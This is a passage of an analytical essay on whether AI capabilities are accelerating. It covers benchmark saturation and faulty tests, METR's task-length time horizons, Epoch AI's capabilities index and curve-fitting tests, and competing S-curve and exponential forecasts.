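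Leaks shorten a benchmark's life, but faulty tasks can lengthen it by keeping scores artificially low. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, had both problems. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% (82 tasks) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who could not guess what those tests required would therefore score at most about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to show that scores can level off because of the test itself, before models reach the limit of their ability.

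### Benchmarks that stall or disappear

Famous benchmarks are a poor sample of benchmarks in general. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Most of the others had too little data to calculate a meaningful trend, let alone the time to reach human level.

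Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 series of record benchmark scores by shape. Each series had at least five results over at least a year. About 43% grew continuously, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed nearly flat before a late burst. A flat series can mean that models have reached the highest possible score, the technology has stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. A chart that includes only benchmarks where AI has passed humans leaves out many of these flat series.

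The data end in 2022, before most of the current general models. Akhtar and colleagues provide a newer picture, based on 60 language benchmarks. They measured saturation by

*S* = e^(−*R*²),

where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. If the gap is half as large as the uncertainty, *S* is 0.78. They counted values of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met this standard. Their measure does not require a human baseline, but it also gives a high value when all the leading models are stuck at a similar low score.

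Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. This small difference is indirect evidence that benchmarks now saturate faster. If 43% of the remaining benchmarks had saturated every year, about 97% would be saturated after six years, so the older benchmarks apparently took much longer.

But researchers tend to abandon saturated benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues included only benchmarks with reasonably current results. Many old benchmarks that saturated quickly may therefore be missing. The difference between the age groups was also not statistically significant. Results from a single date cannot show when each benchmark saturated. Researchers would have to follow all the benchmarks from a given year, including those that later fell out of use, to find out.

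Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did this. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, probably because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. The number of questions can therefore change how long a benchmark appears to last.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A comparison of benchmark lifetimes could support a claim of acceleration if it met the following conditions:

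- The lifetimes run between the same two scores, such as 5% and 95%, or the calculation adjusts for different launch scores.
- The benchmarks have the same discrimination, or researchers have estimated the difference by testing the same models on each.
- If the end point is human level, the people who set the baseline have comparable skill, practice and time.
- The tasks, scoring rule, harness and computing budget stay the same throughout, and any correction leads to new scores for the earlier models.
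- Models have not seen the answers, and they do about as well on new tasks that require the same ability in a different format.
- Someone chooses the benchmarks before knowing the results and keeps those that stall.

Recent benchmarks can seem to be mastered faster than older ones because the slow recent ones are still unsolved, so their completion times are unknown. One solution is to compare the share of benchmarks that models master within two years of launch, counting only those at least two years old. A benchmark from 2010 that took ten years and one from 2023 that is still unsolved would then both count as not mastered within two years.

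A successor to FrontierMath meets some of these conditions. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 maths problems, unsolved in August 2026, that AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. No solutions existed to leak when the set was chosen, and there is no answer key that could be wrong, though a formal statement might still differ from the problem mathematicians meant. However, the benchmark has no human baseline of the usual kind, because people had tried every problem on it and failed.

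## Task length and capability indices as tests for acceleration

A benchmark that lasts only a few months covers too short a period to show whether progress is speeding up. Researchers have built longer series in two ways. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

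*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, saying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, getting a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

To find these times, METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience and used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

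Each model then tried each task about eight times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the item response model again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

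According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, *β* averages about 0.6 on these tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore succeed at about 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, which is consistent with the paper's finding that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A one-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every one-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed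 results on the rest.

The unit also depends on whose work is timed. When METR gave contractors some of its own software problems, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Timing the staff instead would leave the growth rate unchanged if it shortened all horizons by the same factor, but the ratio can vary with the task. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They suspect that SWE-bench Verified's annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

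### How quickly time horizons have grown

The horizon of the best models rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks and new estimates. The last column of the table converts each doubling time into growth per year.

| Period | Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
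|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | Original paper | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Since 2019 | January 2026 table | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 table | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 table | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time is shorter in more recent periods, so growth has accelerated in percentage terms, as premise 4 requires.

Changing the tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The acceleration appears on both suites. On the old one, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

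METR later found a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. This changes the trend little, raising a doubling time of 89 days to about 92. At one doubling every 89 days, horizons double about eight times in two years, and a 20% cut to the newest model's horizon removes a third of one doubling.

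The lack of long tasks is a more serious problem. METR can find the length at which a model fails half the time only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called this suite nearly saturated. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite also had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell.

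The estimates have become very uncertain as a result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. As of 6 October, METR's page listed no later update.

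The choice of success rate also matters more at this end of the scale. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon grew from 4.9 to 12 hours (2.4-fold), but the 80% horizon only from 49 to 70 minutes (1.4-fold). In the original paper, the two horizons had doubled at almost the same rate. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original paper's main authors writes that he still believes its core results but that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

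### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR estimated horizons in other domains from existing benchmarks. It often had to guess how long the tasks would take people, so the figures are rough.

| Type of task | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and software | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
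| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | No estimate |

No domain with a trend showed growth clearly slower than exponential. This is some evidence that METR's software tasks are not a special case, but METR warns that people may build benchmarks mostly in areas where they expect rapid progress. Even in this sample, horizons took several times as long to double in the slowest domain as in the fastest.

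The method is unreliable for video questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that trend would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes. But a longer video does not necessarily take more steps to understand, so the figure would be a poor measure of ability. Price failed as a measure of difficulty on a set of freelance programming jobs, because OpenAI's o1 did not do significantly worse on the better-paid ones.

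The time humans take to complete a task can also be a poor predictor of AI success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) cites Mertens and colleagues, who found this across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The doubling times therefore apply to software and similar work, and extending them to the whole economy would need separate evidence.

### An index without human time

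The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the item response model to estimate each AI model's ability together with each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination, and it does not require timing people.

This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a discrimination of 1. On the easier one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 88%, which puts B three units above A. On the harder one, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C one unit above B. C is therefore four units above A, although the two have no benchmark in common.

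The index's numerical scale is a convention. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7, and Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that GPT-5 scored 150. This rescaling is harmless, but equal differences on the index represent equal differences in ability only if the logistic curve correctly describes how scores rise with ability on every benchmark. The index's units also have no meaning outside the index, unlike hours of work.

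### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of maths problems;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

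For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves.

| Curve | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, or changes once at a date chosen from the data |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
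| Power law | Rises at a pace fitted to the data |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a definite date |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's measure, so a straight line already means exponential growth in hours. The exponential curve means the doubling time shrinks by the same percentage each year.

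A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. For METR's measure, it first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with later results. It then repeated this as it added each later model, a method called expanding-window validation. The main score was the average error over the six months after each cut-off, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

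Epoch AI also checked whether the results depended on which models it included. The usual approach keeps only models that set a record, but Epoch AI also tried including all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another version filled in the days between records, so that a company could not make progress look faster by releasing small improvements more often. Epoch AI also removed one observation or a short block of data at a time to see whether a different curve would rank first.

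The ECI, METR's horizons and the maths index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line fitted from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

This is much better evidence than the games record, because the curves were tested on results outside the data used to fit them. But it doesn't test a forecast made in advance. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that o3 was above the long-run trend, so the idea of a speed-up came partly from the same data that Epoch AI later used.

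Several curves that steepen gradually also predicted well, and gradual acceleration, unlike a sudden break, can disappear on a different scale. Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The study also cannot isolate the cause, because reasoning models arrived while developers were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning and letting models do more computation for each answer.

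The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, where computers can check answers automatically, which gives a clear training signal. Progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. WeirdML is only weak evidence for this, because it also involves programming. WeirdML's steady trend may be due to its strict limits or to the shortage of data from before reasoning models.

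### Whether the tests created the break

The essay discussed earlier, which argues that AI capability has no scale with reliable intervals, explains the 2024 speed-up differently, noting that the tests changed at about the same time as the models.

The time people need to solve a problem may grow exponentially with its difficulty. An adult recalls an answer from the times tables almost instantly but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Research on test-taking supports this, since differences in ability tend to multiply completion times by a constant factor. If human time does grow this way, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing time horizon, and the exponential will reflect how human completion times increase with difficulty as much as how AI improves.

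The essay uses Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to show what follows if capability is instead proportional to the horizon. The horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes, a gain of 426 minutes. By this measure, one version update brought more progress than all AI research up to and including Opus 4.5. The example is less extreme with the 80% horizon, where the gain was about 40% of all earlier progress.

One reply is that this is true of every exponential. Whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest gain exceeds everything that came before it, and people may find that hard to accept. A defender could add that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do twice as much work may be twice as useful. But a longer horizon does not directly produce more useful work. According to the essay, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up while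 horizons were growing several-fold.

This objection applies to treating hours as units of capability. It doesn't affect Epoch AI's result for the horizons, because Epoch AI found acceleration even when using logarithms. To explain that result away, the essay relies on its argument about joining different tests.

METR's suite combines tasks that take up to 30 seconds with tasks that take a minute or more. Longer tasks may have higher discrimination because a model has to get many steps right in a row. If its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. The odds of success rise 2.1-fold for a single step and 2.8-fold for the ten-step task, so the same improvement has a larger effect on the longer task.

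If models improve steadily, their scores could therefore start rising faster when they finish the short tasks and move on to the longer ones. The essay finds that the trend in METR's raw scores bends upwards at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks end. It also finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones in the ECI, or about twice without Epoch AI's statistical adjustment. WeirdML, a single benchmark with low discrimination, showed no acceleration.

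A strange result with Opus 4.6 supports the claim that METR's two groups of tasks behave differently. When all the model's failures on short tasks were changed to successes, its horizon fell by about 25%. METR's curve has one slope for all task lengths, and unexpected failures on short tasks make it flatter. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length.

Higher discrimination probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up. The ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination and adjusts for it, so higher discrimination distorts the index only if the adjustment is wrong. It could be wrong, because the model assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape. But even if the adjustment removed none of the increase in discrimination, a factor of 1.5 would be smaller than the two- to threefold speed-up that Epoch AI found, and a factor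 of two would only match the low end of that range.

The timing in METR's data also fits this explanation poorly. GPT-4 already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, well past the point where the short tasks end. The horizon was still about five minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, then reached almost an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If the join caused the break, we would expect the break to appear earlier. But the short tasks still affect the curves fitted to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the timing does not rule out the explanation. The essay calls its evidence for the ECI far from conclusive.

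Nguyen and Fithian come closest to an independent check, although they cite the essay without testing its claim about 2024. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of assuming that it rises equally with each doubling of human time. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their horizon estimates also scored better than METR's on tasks left out of the fitting.

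The speed-up in METR's chart is present in the models' results and does not come from the conversion into minutes, even though the best models crossed most of this flat stretch in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from its successes and failures without converting it back into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an *R*² of 0.996.

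The essay's explanation could still be right, because Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives every task the same discrimination. A direct test would estimate discrimination separately for the short and long tasks, then check whether the break remains. Repeating the analysis without the short tasks would also help, at least for models from 2023 onwards that can do some of the longer ones.

### S-curves and faster-than-exponential growth

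Some researchers think the same data could show the beginning of a slowdown. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which implies that growth in the horizons, measured in hours, had already begun to slow.

The S-curve from Ge and colleagues fitted past time horizons far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But this comparison gives the S-curve an advantage, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter, and neither curve was tested on new data.

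Later models provide a better test. The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its height at the steepest point. Leading models released around that point, June 2025, had horizons of about 100 minutes on the old suite, which implies a ceiling of a little over three hours. Raising that by 55%, in line with the change in GPT-5's horizon on the new suite, gives about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The lower end of that estimate is 5.3 hours, so the simple S-curve's ceiling was almost certainly too low.

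Ge and colleagues also proposed a more plausible model with two S-curves, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. They multiply the two because reasoning makes a strong basic model more useful. In their fit, basic abilities improved fastest in November 2024, and reasoning would improve fastest in June 2026. Overall progress would then level off unless another breakthrough arrived.

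Several S-curves multiplied together can look exponential for a long time if each new technology takes off as the last one levels off. A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is therefore compatible with a series of separate advances, each of which eventually runs out. AI's progress from chess to Go similarly involved a change of method.

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026. METR's last listed measurement is from May, so its data end just before the forecasts separate. METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. The second reason is convincing, but it also means the data cannot rule out a ceiling that is still some way off.

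Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which grows faster than exponentially. With another year of data, Epoch AI found that several curves with rising growth rates predicted METR's measure well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argues that the data are not enough to tell which growth curve is correct.

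Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Suppose a model reached a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. The horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, in about April 2028 if it doubled every 207 days, or in about January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days. In Ge and colleagues' two-part model, progress levels off instead. A faster-than-exponential curve could bring the date further forward. The original paper's central estimate was mid-2029.

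Even a real acceleration may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budget. Spending rose similarly in the years around AlphaGo.

### What task length fixes in the games argument

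Researchers can estimate time horizons without deciding when a program matched the best humans. They measure a model's success rate on every task, so failures count as much as successes, whereas the games record omits failures.

Human time is also a better measure of difficulty than the number of positions in a game. The number of positions ranks gomoku far above chess, although a program solved gomoku first. In the original paper, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. Researchers can check this relationship for each new set of tasks and drop the measure where it fails, as METR did with videos.

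The horizon and the ECI also follow general models across many tasks instead of a specialised program for each game, so they are better evidence for premise 3, at least within programming and mathematics. They include many more observations, though fewer than the number of tasks suggests. Kwa and colleagues based their 2024–2025 trend on only seven leading models, and an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all seven estimates together.

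Like the gaps between games, the steps between METR's tasks are uneven, since a tenfold increase in the time horizon is much easier in some ranges than in others. The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. Switching to the new suite alone shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by about a month. Researchers can measure these effects by testing the same models on different tasks, but they can't do this with the three famous matches.

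Neither measure separates better methods from higher spending. A longer horizon counts the same whether training the model took ten times as much computing power as training its predecessor or no more. It is therefore unclear how much of the acceleration since 2024 would have happened on a constant budget.
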